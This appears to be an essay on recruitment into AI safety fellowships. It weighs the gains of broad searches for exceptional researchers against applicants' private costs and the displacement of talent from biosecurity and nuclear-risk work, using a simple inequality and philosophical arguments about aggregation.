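A published acceptance rate is better than none, but almost no applicant's chances match it. A commenter on Pivotal's calculator pointed out that a few applicants may each have a good chance while most have almost none. Suppose that 1,000 people apply for 35 places, and that 100 strong applicants each have a 30% chance. The other 900 compete for about five places, so each has a 0.6% chance. If ten such programmes decide independently, a strong applicant has a 97% chance of at least one offer and a weaker one has a 5% chance. Someone who relied on the average rate of 3.5% would expect a 30% chance.

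Programmes could publish applicants' chances of an offer at different scores, and what rejected applicants were doing a year or two later. The information about rejected applicants would be particularly useful to committed entrants, who need to know whether people like them get into the field at all. *Most Biomedical PostDocs Lose Out on Salary and Tenure*, an interview about Kahn and Ginther's research, similarly urges supervisors to tell trainees frankly if they have little chance of a tenure-track job.

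Rejection letters seldom do this. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* reviews letters from more than twenty programmes and finds that almost all of them invite people to reapply, whatever their prospects. Nearly half recommend BlueDot, which is frustrating for anyone who has already taken its courses. Some programmes do better. ML4Good, which runs introductory courses, has seven versions of its letter for different kinds of applicant, and Lateral Workshop tells its strongest rejected candidates that they came close. Horizon, which runs a career accelerator, invites its strongest rejected applicants to an expenses-paid workshop in Washington and offers them $400 in credit towards having their applications reviewed.

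Simple mistakes can make rejection worse. The applicant who logged 60 hours reports that the Center for Human-Compatible AI accidentally invited everyone to its second stage, rejected many of them an hour later, and rejected them again the following week. Another programme's email showed each rejected applicant the names of all the others. SPAR rejected the applicant because of a misunderstanding, and reversed the decision only after two mentors asked what had happened.

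*AI Fellowship Rejection Letter Templates and Lessons* proposes that every programme keep at least two letters with useful next steps. This would take little time or money, but the letters are mainly meant to stop people from dropping out, which is the right decision for some applicants. A letter that always suggests another course may keep those applicants spending money on a career they won't get.

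*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that programmes pass applicants who narrowly miss a place straight to another programme. This may be difficult because programmes may not trust each other's judgement, staff have little time, and data-protection law may limit what programmes can share. Sharing test results is easier, and Astra already accepts coding scores and references from MATS. This saves time for applicants and their referees but, like passing applicants on, doesn't create more places.

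Blunt rejections could also do harm, since selectors who judge applications badly will sometimes tell an exceptional person to give up. A programme could test whether candour helps by telling a random half of its rejected applicants their scores and how often people with similar scores succeed. A year later, it could ask both groups how long they kept trying, what they spent, and where they work.

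## What other catastrophic-risk fields lose

Someone who spends a year trying and failing to enter AI safety bears most of the loss personally, but another field may also lose that year of work. If an AI safety organisation hires the person, the other field may lose the rest of their career. The fifth premise of the search argument has to cover this loss to other fields, called displacement, as well as what entrants themselves give up.

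Displacement matters most for fields that deal with other catastrophes, because they are small and recruit many of the same people as AI safety. These fields include biosecurity, which covers pandemics and biological weapons; nuclear risk, which includes arms control and securing nuclear material; and disaster resilience, which includes plans for feeding people if a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption ruined harvests.

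### Four questions about displacement

How much another field loses when someone pursues AI safety depends on four questions.

1. Would the entrant otherwise have worked in that field?
2. Could the field have hired them?
3. Would someone equally good have filled the post?
4. Does the entrant move there after AI safety rejects them?

If a student who enters AI safety would otherwise have had a one-in-five chance of choosing nuclear policy and then a one-in-four chance of finding a job in it, nuclear policy loses a worker in one case out of twenty. Even then, it loses very little if the next candidate is nearly as good.

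When a machine-learning graduate goes into AI safety instead of joining a software company, the company loses an engineer, but biosecurity and nuclear risk lose little or nothing.

A biologist who turns down a funded job at a biosecurity organisation is at the other extreme. The field loses the difference between what the biologist and the runner-up would contribute, which may be large if the post is specialised and few people are qualified. If the runner-up leaves another biosecurity job to take this one, that job must be filled too, and so on until someone from outside the field fills a vacancy. If AI safety organisations reject the biologist a year later, the original job will probably no longer be available, though the biologist may find another.

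The loss is harder to assess for an undecided policy student. Without AI safety, the student might have gone into nuclear policy, a consultancy or a government department with no connection to catastrophic risk, and may not know which. After a rejection, the student could take any of these paths or apply to AI safety again.

Other catastrophic-risk fields therefore lose little when a pipeline recruits mostly machine-learning graduates, but they lose more as programmes look for people with more varied backgrounds, which the search argument encourages.

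### What entrants would otherwise have done

No study seems to have measured displacement from these fields into AI safety. The closest evidence comes from *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, in which Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues asked fellows from a single cohort what they would most likely have done that winter if MATS had not existed.

| Most likely alternative to MATS | Share of fellows |
|---|---|
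| Independent alignment research without a mentor | 24% |
| Work at a technology company, outside alignment | 21% |
| Independent alignment research with a mentor | 13% |
| Classes | 13% |

Up to 37% of the fellows would therefore have done AI safety research anyway. The four answers cover at most 71% of fellows, so some of the others may have been drawn away from other catastrophic-risk fields, but none of the fellows Rocket and colleagues quote on this question mentioned biosecurity or nuclear risk. One would have had "a regular software development job", and another would have done the Astra fellowship or, failing that, doctoral research.

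These answers make heavy displacement look unlikely, at least for that cohort. But the question covered only one winter, and a student who would have spent it in class might have chosen biosecurity a year later. Only the 63 people admitted, out of 429 applicants, were asked, and MATS recruited much more narrowly then than it does now.

Surveys of effective altruists, many of whom consider several causes before choosing one, cover more people but provide less information about careers. Rethink Priorities' *EAS2019 Cause Prioritization* found that 42% of respondents had changed their main cause since joining the movement. Of those, 57% had moved away from global poverty, and 54% had moved towards the long-term future and catastrophic risks. So at most 18% of all respondents had left a cause other than global poverty, and only some of them can have left biosecurity or nuclear risk. Because the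 survey grouped AI with other catastrophic risks, some of the people who moved towards that category may have moved into biosecurity.

Pedersen and Moss, in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, found that respondents gave AI risk higher priority than in 2022, and biosecurity and nuclear security lower priority. About 35% called AI a top priority, compared with 15% for biosecurity. But another 47% put biosecurity near the top, and a respondent who rates AI higher may never have planned to work in another field.

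Career advice has changed in the same direction. 80,000 Hours said in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) that it would do "little to no investigation" of promising careers unrelated to AI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of what people can do.) The organisation accepted that this would leave those areas more neglected, and suggested that someone else might start a careers service for biosecurity or nuclear security.

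In July 2026, 80,000 Hours also narrowed its job board. *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) announced that the board would no longer list mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. It would still list junior jobs in those three areas, along with biosecurity and nuclear jobs. 80,000 Hours hopes that people who take the junior jobs will build skills and later use them to work on AI, so it sees some displacement from global health and animal welfare as desirable, though only after a few years.

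Since the 2025 change, about 88% of the board's users have clicked only or mostly on jobs relevant to AI. This may mean that few of them would have considered nuclear policy anyway. The advice may also have changed their minds already, because 80,000 Hours has ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016.

### Whether other fields had jobs for them

A field can lose a junior entrant only if it had a job for that person. Nobody appears to publish how many junior posts biosecurity or nuclear organisations have failed to fill, so the evidence is mostly general statements, which conflict.

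Funders and organisers say that biosecurity is short of people. *Open Philanthropy’s Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness*, a recruitment notice from before the funder became Coefficient Giving, called the area "severely lacking in talent" and said that most of the advertised jobs required no biology background. *If you’re agentic, work in biosecurity*, by an organiser who helps students move into catastrophic-risk work, also says that the main constraint is a lack of people.

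Biosecurity can seem full to someone looking for a first job. In *Is biosecurity oversaturated*, an engineering undergraduate reports that technical jobs are scarce and often senior. Every listing the student saw on LinkedIn had at least 300 applicants per place, and the student guesses that 50 or more of them are qualified. This is one person's impression of one kind of job, and online listings attract many people who aren't serious candidates.

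The two accounts are compatible if biosecurity, like AI safety, is short of people who need little supervision. *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity* concedes that the field is geared towards mid-career and senior professionals, and mainly wants people who will build teams and start organisations. In May 2026, Coefficient Giving was looking for more than ten grantmakers and senior generalists for its catastrophic-risk teams, including biosecurity, and said that people were a bigger bottleneck than funding. The posts were open to all levels of seniority, and most didn't require deep technical expertise. But the average grantmaker is responsible for more than $10 million a year, so few recent graduates would have got a post.

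Biosecurity therefore probably loses little when an ordinary junior applicant chooses AI safety, but it may lose a lot when someone who could have started a new project without waiting for a job opening does so.

Jobs in nuclear security, which involve protecting weapons, materials and facilities, are different from jobs in nuclear policy. The Stimson Center's *Securing the Future*, a report on the American nuclear security workforce, describes difficulties in recruiting and keeping specialists. It also recommends that employers reconsider their minimum qualifications and make it easier to move in from related fields. If employers are asking for too much, junior candidates could do some of these jobs. But guarding nuclear material is very different from research on preventing nuclear war, and few AI safety applicants are likely to have been considering it.

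Arms control think tanks and advocacy groups have the opposite problem. Scoville Fellowship's *The case for more fun in the nuke field* (2026), written by a young person in the field, says that non-proliferation and disarmament organisations generally hire very little, and that teams often have only one or two people under 27. According to Pacific Forum's *The Pilot*, career opportunities in nuclear policy have narrowed as governments and philanthropists moved money to pandemics, AI and climate change.

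A graduate who chooses AI safety over disarmament in 2026 may therefore be no loss to disarmament, because there was no job for them there. Pacific Forum worries that a field that hires few young people may eventually have too few experts. A smaller AI safety pipeline wouldn't solve that problem unless someone also paid for junior disarmament jobs.

For disaster resilience, there seems to be no comparable evidence on vacancies at all.

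### One exceptional person in a small field

The search argument depends on a few researchers contributing far more than the rest. If that is true of AI safety, it is probably also true of biosecurity, and then the average entrant's contribution is a poor measure of what biosecurity loses.

*Why we’re launching the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship* (2026) cites an estimate that only about 160 people work full-time on existential risk from biology. Perhaps fewer than 30 of them work on defence in depth, which means protecting people regardless of which pathogen appears. The main examples are masks, clean indoor air, early detection and fast development of medicines.

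The next table shows how much the best researcher would matter in fields of different sizes if output varied as much as physicists' career citations (σ = 0.87). The largest field is roughly the size of AI safety, which has a few thousand researchers.

| People in the field | Typical output of the best researcher (average = 1) | Share of the field's output |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.9 | 13% |
| 160 | 6.7 | 4% |
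| 3,000 | 14 | 0.5% |

The best researcher in a larger field tends to be better, but the field depends on that person much less. In a field with fewer than 30 people spread across four kinds of defence, a project may exist only because one person decided to start it.

Not everyone who is exceptional at AI safety research would be exceptional elsewhere. Suppose a researcher at the 99th percentile in AI safety does the work of 5.2 average researchers in that field. If ability in AI safety and ability in biosecurity have a correlation of 0.5, the same person would be expected to do the work of 2.5 average biosecurity researchers. With a correlation of 0.9, the figure would be 4.5.

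80,000 Hours argues that how well someone fits a type of job usually doesn't depend on the cause, because every area needs operations, strategy and communications. It makes this argument to people who think they are better suited to causes other than AI. But if people's strengths carry over easily, displacement is worse, because those who would do best in AI safety are also the people biosecurity organizations would most like to hire.

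If an average researcher replaces the person in this example, biosecurity loses between 1.5 and 3.5 researchers' worth of work, depending on the correlation. If it loses a hundred people but equally good applicants take their places, it loses no work. The number of biologists who apply to AI safety programmes is therefore a poor measure of displacement, which depends much more on whether the few most able ones would otherwise have worked in biosecurity.

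An exceptional researcher who joins AI safety might not otherwise have contributed to another catastrophic-risk field. Biosecurity organisations also have to recognise exceptional people before they can use them, and *If you’re agentic, work in biosecurity* reports that mentor availability is the biggest constraint on research programmes. A brilliant graduate who would never have got a trial place in biosecurity is no loss to the field. Displacement is therefore most serious among people who already have an offer, a supervisor or a project in another field, and AI safety programmes could identify many of them by asking applicants.

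### Whether AI safety should have these people anyway

One reply is that displacement can be good, because AI is the larger or more urgent risk. 80,000 Hours thinks AI able to transform the world could quite plausibly arrive within five years, and that making this go well is now the most important thing anyone can do, even for human health and animal welfare. It accepts that work unrelated to AI is still much more tractable, but doesn't think this outweighs the urgency of work on AI.

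An extra person doesn't always do more good in the field with the larger risk. Suppose the value of an extra researcher falls in proportion to the number already at work. With 3,000 people on AI safety and 160 on biological existential risk, the risk from AI would have to be almost 19 times as large for an extra researcher to do equal good in either field. The required ratio may be smaller, since many people in public health and government who aren't counted in the 160 also reduce biological risk.

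Abbey, a member of Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, reaches a similar conclusion in *A call for biosecurity fieldbuilding*, writing that biosecurity is now probably neglected relative to AI safety on the margin. The claim is informal and has no calculation behind it, but the team mostly funds AI work and has no obvious reason to exaggerate another field's needs.

The argument from urgency also applies to biosecurity. AI is making it easier to design dangerous pathogens, and *Why we’re launching the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship* predicts a window of vulnerability sometime in the next 3 to 15 years, before defences catch up. 80,000 Hours seems to agree that biosecurity is urgent, since it kept it on its job board. So the argument is a stronger reason to take people from climate policy than from biosecurity.

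Another reply is that other fields lack money more than applicants. This is convincing for nuclear policy, which would gain more from a new funder than from fifty more graduates. MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* records roughly $100 million in nuclear grants from 2015 to 2020 and a plan to leave the field after final grants in 2023. Todd writes in *Here’s the funding gap that gets me the most emotionally worked up* that nuclear security gets less philanthropic attention than AI safety, and that even a fairly small donor to nuclear security could make a difference. Some money is still available, though. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* mentions a second call for proposals in May 2026 from a consortium that funds work on nuclear risk.

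The reply is much weaker for biosecurity. Coefficient Giving expected to give around $1 billion in 2026 to AI safety and catastrophic biological risk combined. That spring it also called for biosecurity proposals and offered funding to individuals who wanted to move into the field. Biosecurity has money available for people who can use it well, so losing them to AI safety harms the field.

### MATS's biosecurity track

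AI safety programmes can also supply other fields with people. SPAR has added biosecurity projects, and Pivotal now runs the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship, for at least 20 people, alongside its AI safety fellowship. If some of those fellows would otherwise have gone into software, biosecurity gains people through organisations that the AI safety field built.

MATS's *Autumn 2026* lists biosecurity as a track for the first time. MATS says it added the track because AI models are becoming more useful for laboratory work and biological design, and because existing defences weren't built for this. It wants projects with a realistic chance of making a difference within 6 to 12 months.

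In one project, a group of mentors measures how much AI helps novices in a real laboratory. Mentors at Fourth Eon Biosecurity work on screening orders for synthetic DNA, so that companies don't make dangerous sequences for the wrong customer. A third group studies stockpiles of protective equipment and improvised shelters. MATS's *Evan Fields* describes a mentor from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, who is exploring new ways to detect threats in genetic sequencing data.

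The track could reduce or increase displacement. MATS expects strong candidates from machine learning and engineering as well as from biology, epidemiology and public health. A software engineer who spends ten weeks on DNA screening and then joins a biosecurity organisation is a clear gain for that field. An epidemiologist who would have worked on pandemic preparedness but instead tests chatbots at an AI company may be a loss. Several of the projects test AI models, and only one is mainly about physical defences such as protective equipment.

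In the same round, MATS also encouraged policy professionals with backgrounds in biosecurity and nuclear policy to apply. Anyone who does so to work on AI policy is moving out of those fields.

The first cohort finished on 4 December 2026, and no results seem to have appeared yet. A list of papers wouldn't settle the matter, because MATS would also need to know where the fellows go next and what they would have done without the track. Its existing methods aren't designed for this. The analysis of its 2025 alumni survey classes employers as AI safety organisations, leading AI companies, government or academia, so someone who joined a biosecurity non-profit would be hard to spot.

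MATS could fill most of the gap by adding two questions to its application form, one about what the applicant will do if rejected and one about any job offers they hold. It could then send applicants a short email a year later to ask what they did. Unlike the winter 2023–24 survey, this would cover rejected applicants and provide the first real estimate of how many of them go on to work in another catastrophic-risk field.

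### Referring applicants to other fields

Programmes that can't avoid attracting people whom other fields could use can at least help those people move on quickly. Coefficient Giving uses a single process to consider each candidate for every team they are interested in, so someone who applies to both AI governance and biosecurity fills in one form. Similarly, MATS has one general application for seven tracks in its winter 2027 cohort, including biosecurity, and people who applied earlier in 2026 can reuse their answers.

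These systems depend on applicants choosing the other field themselves. An engineer who has never thought about air filtration won't select the biosecurity track, even though Abbey identifies places with a lot of biological or physical engineering talent as good locations for new biosecurity programmes. Staff who read applications could suggest the other track to such people before final selection. MATS has no track for nuclear risk or disaster resilience, so someone suited to those fields would need a referral to another organisation.

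Shared application forms also make it easier to leave biosecurity. A biologist applying to the biosecurity track can select an AI track on the same form, and may accept whichever offer comes first. Programmes could reduce this risk by having biosecurity and AI mentors review such candidates at the same time, so that nobody has to choose before hearing from both.

Biosecurity groups have begun to build their own systems for finding talent. *Announcing the Oxford Biosecurity Group Talent Database* (Lin BL, 2026) invites people who want to lead projects or start organisations in the field. An AI safety programme could refer its strongest rejected founders to the database with almost no effort. The database would be less useful to the typical rejected applicant, who wants a supervisor and a salary.

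Referrals work best when the other field has room. If a programme referred 500 rejected machine-learning students to biosecurity fellowships, most would be rejected again, because those fellowships are short of mentors too. The programme would do better to refer the 20 whose skills biosecurity organisations have said they want, and to do it within days, before the applicants spend another six months preparing for AI safety.

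## When the gains of the search exceed its costs

The search argument's premises fit into one inequality. Widening the pipeline pays if

*qV* > *c* + *dw*

| Symbol | Meaning | Section that discusses it |
|---|---|---|
| *q* | Chance that an added person is exceptional, is found, and would not have come otherwise | "Whether exceptional researchers would have come without broad recruitment" |
| *V* | Value of such a find | "How unequally research output is distributed" |
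| *c* | Average private cost per added person | "What unplaced entrants lose and gain" |
| *d* | Chance of displacement | "What other catastrophic-risk fields lose" |
| *w* | Value of the displaced work | "What other catastrophic-risk fields lose" |

The unit throughout is an ordinary research career, which is 40 years, or 80,000 hours, of a typical safety researcher's work. Private costs don't convert neatly into this unit. The imaginary entrant who lost $64,000 gave up 0.8 of a year's pay, or 0.02 of the pay from a forty-year career. Setting *c* at 0.02 therefore treats a year of that person's pay as worth the same as a year of safety research. If the research is worth more to the world than the pay, *c* should be smaller.

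The inequality leaves out programme costs and supervisors' time, which are trivial for an extra applicant but not for an extra fellow. A trial that uses up half a year of research, as in the earlier example of when to stop searching, adds 0.0125 to the right-hand side. The inequality also leaves out the benefits of training and the harm done by recruits who go on to make AI more capable.

### Three cases

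| Added person | *c* | *d* | *w* | *V* | Break-even *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant who spends 10 hours | 0.000125 | 0 | – | 20 | 1 in 160,000 |
| Committed entrant who spends about ten months | 0.02 | 0.05 | 1 | 20 | 1 in 290 |
| Committed entrant who spends two years, with more displacement and a less valuable find | 0.05 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 | 1 in 20 |

For the gains to exceed the costs, the committed entrant in the second row has to be about 560 times as likely to be an exceptional researcher as the applicant in the first. Displacement accounts for most of the cost in both lower rows, even though its probability is only 5% in one and 20% in the other, because losing a whole career is much worse than losing ten months.

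The search argument supports inviting many people to apply far more easily than it supports urging many people to commit their careers. Asking someone for ten hours can be justified even if the argument's defenders are badly wrong about how common exceptional researchers are.

### A rough estimate of *q*

Nobody has measured *q*, but the summer 2026 selection figures from MATS give a starting point. Only the first row of the next table is data.

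| Step | Assumption | Chance per added applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Receives an offer | 126 of 2,203 | 1 in 17 |
| Is exceptional | 1 fellow in 50 | 1 in 870 |
| Adds to the number of exceptional fellows when places are fixed | Selection accuracy of 0.5 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Is recognised and then employed | Half | 1 in 4,100 |
| Would not have come otherwise | A quarter | 1 in 16,000 |

Very little evidence supports the guess of one fellow in 50. MATS finds that mentors consider roughly a quarter to a third of fellows high quality, but that is a much lower standard than doing the work of 20 people.

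The third row is included because an added applicant who wins a place takes it from someone else, who might also have been exceptional. In the earlier model of selection, doubling the applicants for 126 places raises the expected number of exceptional fellows from 2.5 to 3.6, or about one more for 2,203 extra applicants. At an accuracy of 0.2, the final figure would be about 1 in 48,000 instead of 1 in 16,000.

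The last row could easily be too generous. If only one in ten of the people found would otherwise have stayed away, similar to the 10% effect 80,000 Hours assumed for BlueDot's courses, *q* falls to about 1 in 41,000. An applicant's chances also depend on the track. MATS made offers to about 6% of those who selected its empirical track and 2% of those who selected compute infrastructure, so a campaign that mainly attracted compute infrastructure applicants would find fewer people.

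All of these figures are well above 1 in 160,000, so the gains from inviting applications exceed the costs. This would not hold if selection were close to random. With the other guesses unchanged, selection accuracy has to be at least about 0.06. MATS considers ranking within the top fifth largely guesswork, which suggests that accuracy could be below 0.06 in that group, where it matters.

Committed entrants do much worse. If one in three of them wins a place on a fellowship like MATS, and the other guesses stay the same, *q* is 1 in 1,200, about a quarter of what the ten-month case requires. This ignores the fact that they take places from each other. Even someone certain of a place would have a *q* of only 1 in 400. If a stipend covers that person's private costs, the break-even figure is also 1 in 400, so an extra trial place is a close call even before counting the mentor's time. Good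 training could make the place worthwhile, but then the search would be only part of the justification.

The rough estimate also implies a limit on how much time a programme can reasonably require of each applicant. With a *q* of 1 in 16,000 and a *V* of 20, each added applicant brings an expected gain of 0.00125 careers, or about 100 hours. A selection process that takes 20 hours is well within this limit, but one that leads people to study full-time for three months beforehand far exceeds it.

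An invitation to apply can lead people to spend months preparing. Suppose that some of the people a campaign reaches prepare for ten months because of it, that the loss is 0.07 careers per person, including displacement, and that the preparation doesn't improve the search. The campaign's losses exceed its gains once more than about one in 60 of its applicants does this. Programmes would need to ask applicants how long they prepared, and why, to know whether the share is above that level.

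### Which inputs matter most

Whether the search is worthwhile depends most on what the pipeline asks people to do. Among committed entrants, it depends most on how valuable an exceptional researcher is and how long the work will matter. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time in the ten-month case.

| Change | Break-even *q* |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 290 |
| *c* rises from 0.02 to 0.05 | 1 in 200 |
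| *d* rises from 0.05 to 0.2 | 1 in 91 |
| *V* falls from 20 to 5 | 1 in 71 |
| The find's work matters for 4 years instead of 40 | 1 in 29 |

In the last row, someone who does the work of 20 ordinary researchers contributes 80 years of research, or only two forty-year careers. If the displaced work would also have mattered for only four years, the figure is 1 in 80. The same change raises the threshold for a ten-hour application to 1 in 16,000, no better than the rough estimate of *q*. A defender could reply that the last few years before AI takes over the research are worth much more than ordinary years, which may be true but needs an argument.

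*V* and *q* also can't be chosen separately, because the more valuable a find has to be, the fewer people qualify. If fellows varied as much as physicists do in citations, the best one in 50 would on average do the work of about nine ordinary researchers, and only one in 3,500 would do the work of 20. For the best one in 50 to average 20, the spread σ would have to be about 1.2 instead of 0.87. With a *V* of nine, the most time a programme can ask of each applicant falls from 100 hours to about 40.

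### Who bears the losses

The inequality adds up gains and losses as though they all fell to one person, which is how a funder treats its own grants. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* describes two $1 million grants as equally promising if one would certainly prevent 500 deaths and the other has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. In 2016 the same funder, then called Open Philanthropy, wrote that it was open to supporting work more than 90% likely to fail. A funder can average over hundreds of grants, so its successes make up for its failures, but an entrant has only one career and gets no income from other people's successes.

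John Rawls raised a general version of this worry when he objected that theories that let some people's gains offset other people's losses fail to take the separateness of persons seriously. Zhang (2024) defends a middle position in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*. On this view, curing any number of minor headaches can't outweigh saving a life, but preventing enough cases of paraplegia can, because paraplegia is serious enough to be weighed against death.

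Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, applies this kind of view to AI. A philanthropist can save ten patients who will otherwise die, or fund AI security research that halves a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe fatal to 100 million people. The research saves 50 lives in expectation. But it reduces each person's risk only slightly, and in no possible outcome do 50 people die, since either all 100 million die or none do. Curran concludes that anyone sceptical of adding up small claims should treat the patients.

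The same reasoning applies to a pipeline. Suppose 1,000 added entrants each lose ten months' pay, and the one exceptional researcher among them lowers everybody's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by one in ten million. Across eight billion people, that saves 800 lives in expectation. But hardly anyone would give up ten months' pay to avoid so small a risk, so under a theory that compares people one at a time, each entrant's loss would outweigh any other person's gain.

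Curran uses a test from the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve for when small claims may be added up against a larger one. The small claims count only if a person could permissibly avoid the smaller loss rather than save someone else from the larger one. It would be wrong to refuse to cross a road to help a choking child for fear of a stray car, so tiny risks of death don't count against a near-certain death. It also seems wrong to refuse a one-in-ten-million risk of death when accepting it would save a stranger ten months' income. But refusing seems fine if it would only save the stranger ten hours of filling in forms. If these judgements are right, small benefits to billions of people can justify asking someone to give up hours but not months, which is close to the result of the arithmetic.

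Some philosophers reject the whole objection. *Aggregation and the Separateness of Persons* (2013) considers several interpretations of Rawls's phrase and argues that none gives a reason against adding up gains and losses across people.

A more practical reply is that entrants volunteer, unlike most of the people discussed in these debates. The central example in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) is an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm to debris from a passing aircraft. Someone who knows the odds and chooses to spend a year preparing for AI safety has a much weaker complaint than the farmer. The reply doesn't cover people who were misled about their chances. It also doesn't cover people whom the displaced work would have protected from a pandemic, since they had no say at all.

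Endörfer argues that the farmer is owed compensation for the arm he lost, not for the one-in-a-million risk he faced beforehand. For entrants, that would mean paying those who end up badly off, even if the gamble looked reasonable when they took it. Programmes can't easily tell who was really preparing, so limiting the burden is more workable than full compensation. A programme could ask anyone for no more than about 100 hours of unpaid work before a paid trial, and tell people plainly not to do more for the programme's sake. This would answer most of the objection about who bears the losses, but not the part about other fields.

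### Whether a large enough find justifies any intake

Suppose *V* is set at a million because one researcher might prevent human extinction. The ten-month case then breaks even at 1 in 14 million, which could justify a campaign urging every adult in a large country to give up ten months to find a handful of exceptional researchers.

This problem also arises outside AI safety. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth 100 years with a slightly lower probability, and so on. Each trade looks sensible, but after 50,000 of them the ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory must either accept such long shots (recklessness),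 sometimes turn down an arbitrarily larger gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk (timidity), or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

To avoid recklessness, someone who maximises expected value has to put an upper limit on how good an outcome can be. Beckstead and Thomas think this has implausible results too. For example, events in remote parts of the universe that nobody can affect could change which action is best.

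A more modest limit on *V* is enough for a pipeline, because *V* is measured in ordinary research careers. In a field with 3,000 ordinary researchers, one person with a *V* of 3,000 would contribute half of the field's total output, and one with a *V* of a million would contribute 99.7%. If output varied like physicists' citations, the best of 3,000 researchers would typically do the work of about 20 ordinary ones. Even someone who expects a far heavier tail should find it hard to defend a *V* in the thousands. Also, only one person at a time could contribute half of the total.

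Higher stakes don't raise *V* either. If preventing an AI catastrophe is worth a thousand times more than people thought, so is an ordinary safety career, and the ratio between the two stays the same. Higher stakes do lower *c*, since ten months of someone's income becomes negligible by comparison. But even with *c* at zero and the other inputs unchanged, *q* still has to exceed 1 in 400, because the displaced work may also prevent catastrophes.

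Hiller and Hasan (2023) make a related point in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, about a stranger who demands money in return for a tiny chance of a vast reward. They model their "many muggers" reply on the objection to Pascal's wager that there are many possible gods to bet on. Likewise, a biologist with a tiny chance of saving the world from AI may have a similar chance of saving it from a pandemic.

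There is also a practical reason to be careful with large values of *V*. Coefficient Giving suspects that its models and intuitions are more often optimistic than pessimistic, so it sometimes prefers a safer option even when a riskier one looks better in theory. An estimate of *q* built from four guesses deserves at least as much suspicion.

Very high stakes could still justify an almost unlimited intake of people who displace nothing and take up no one's supervision time. The inequality hardly protects these people, so any limit on what programmes ask of them has to rest on fairness to them.
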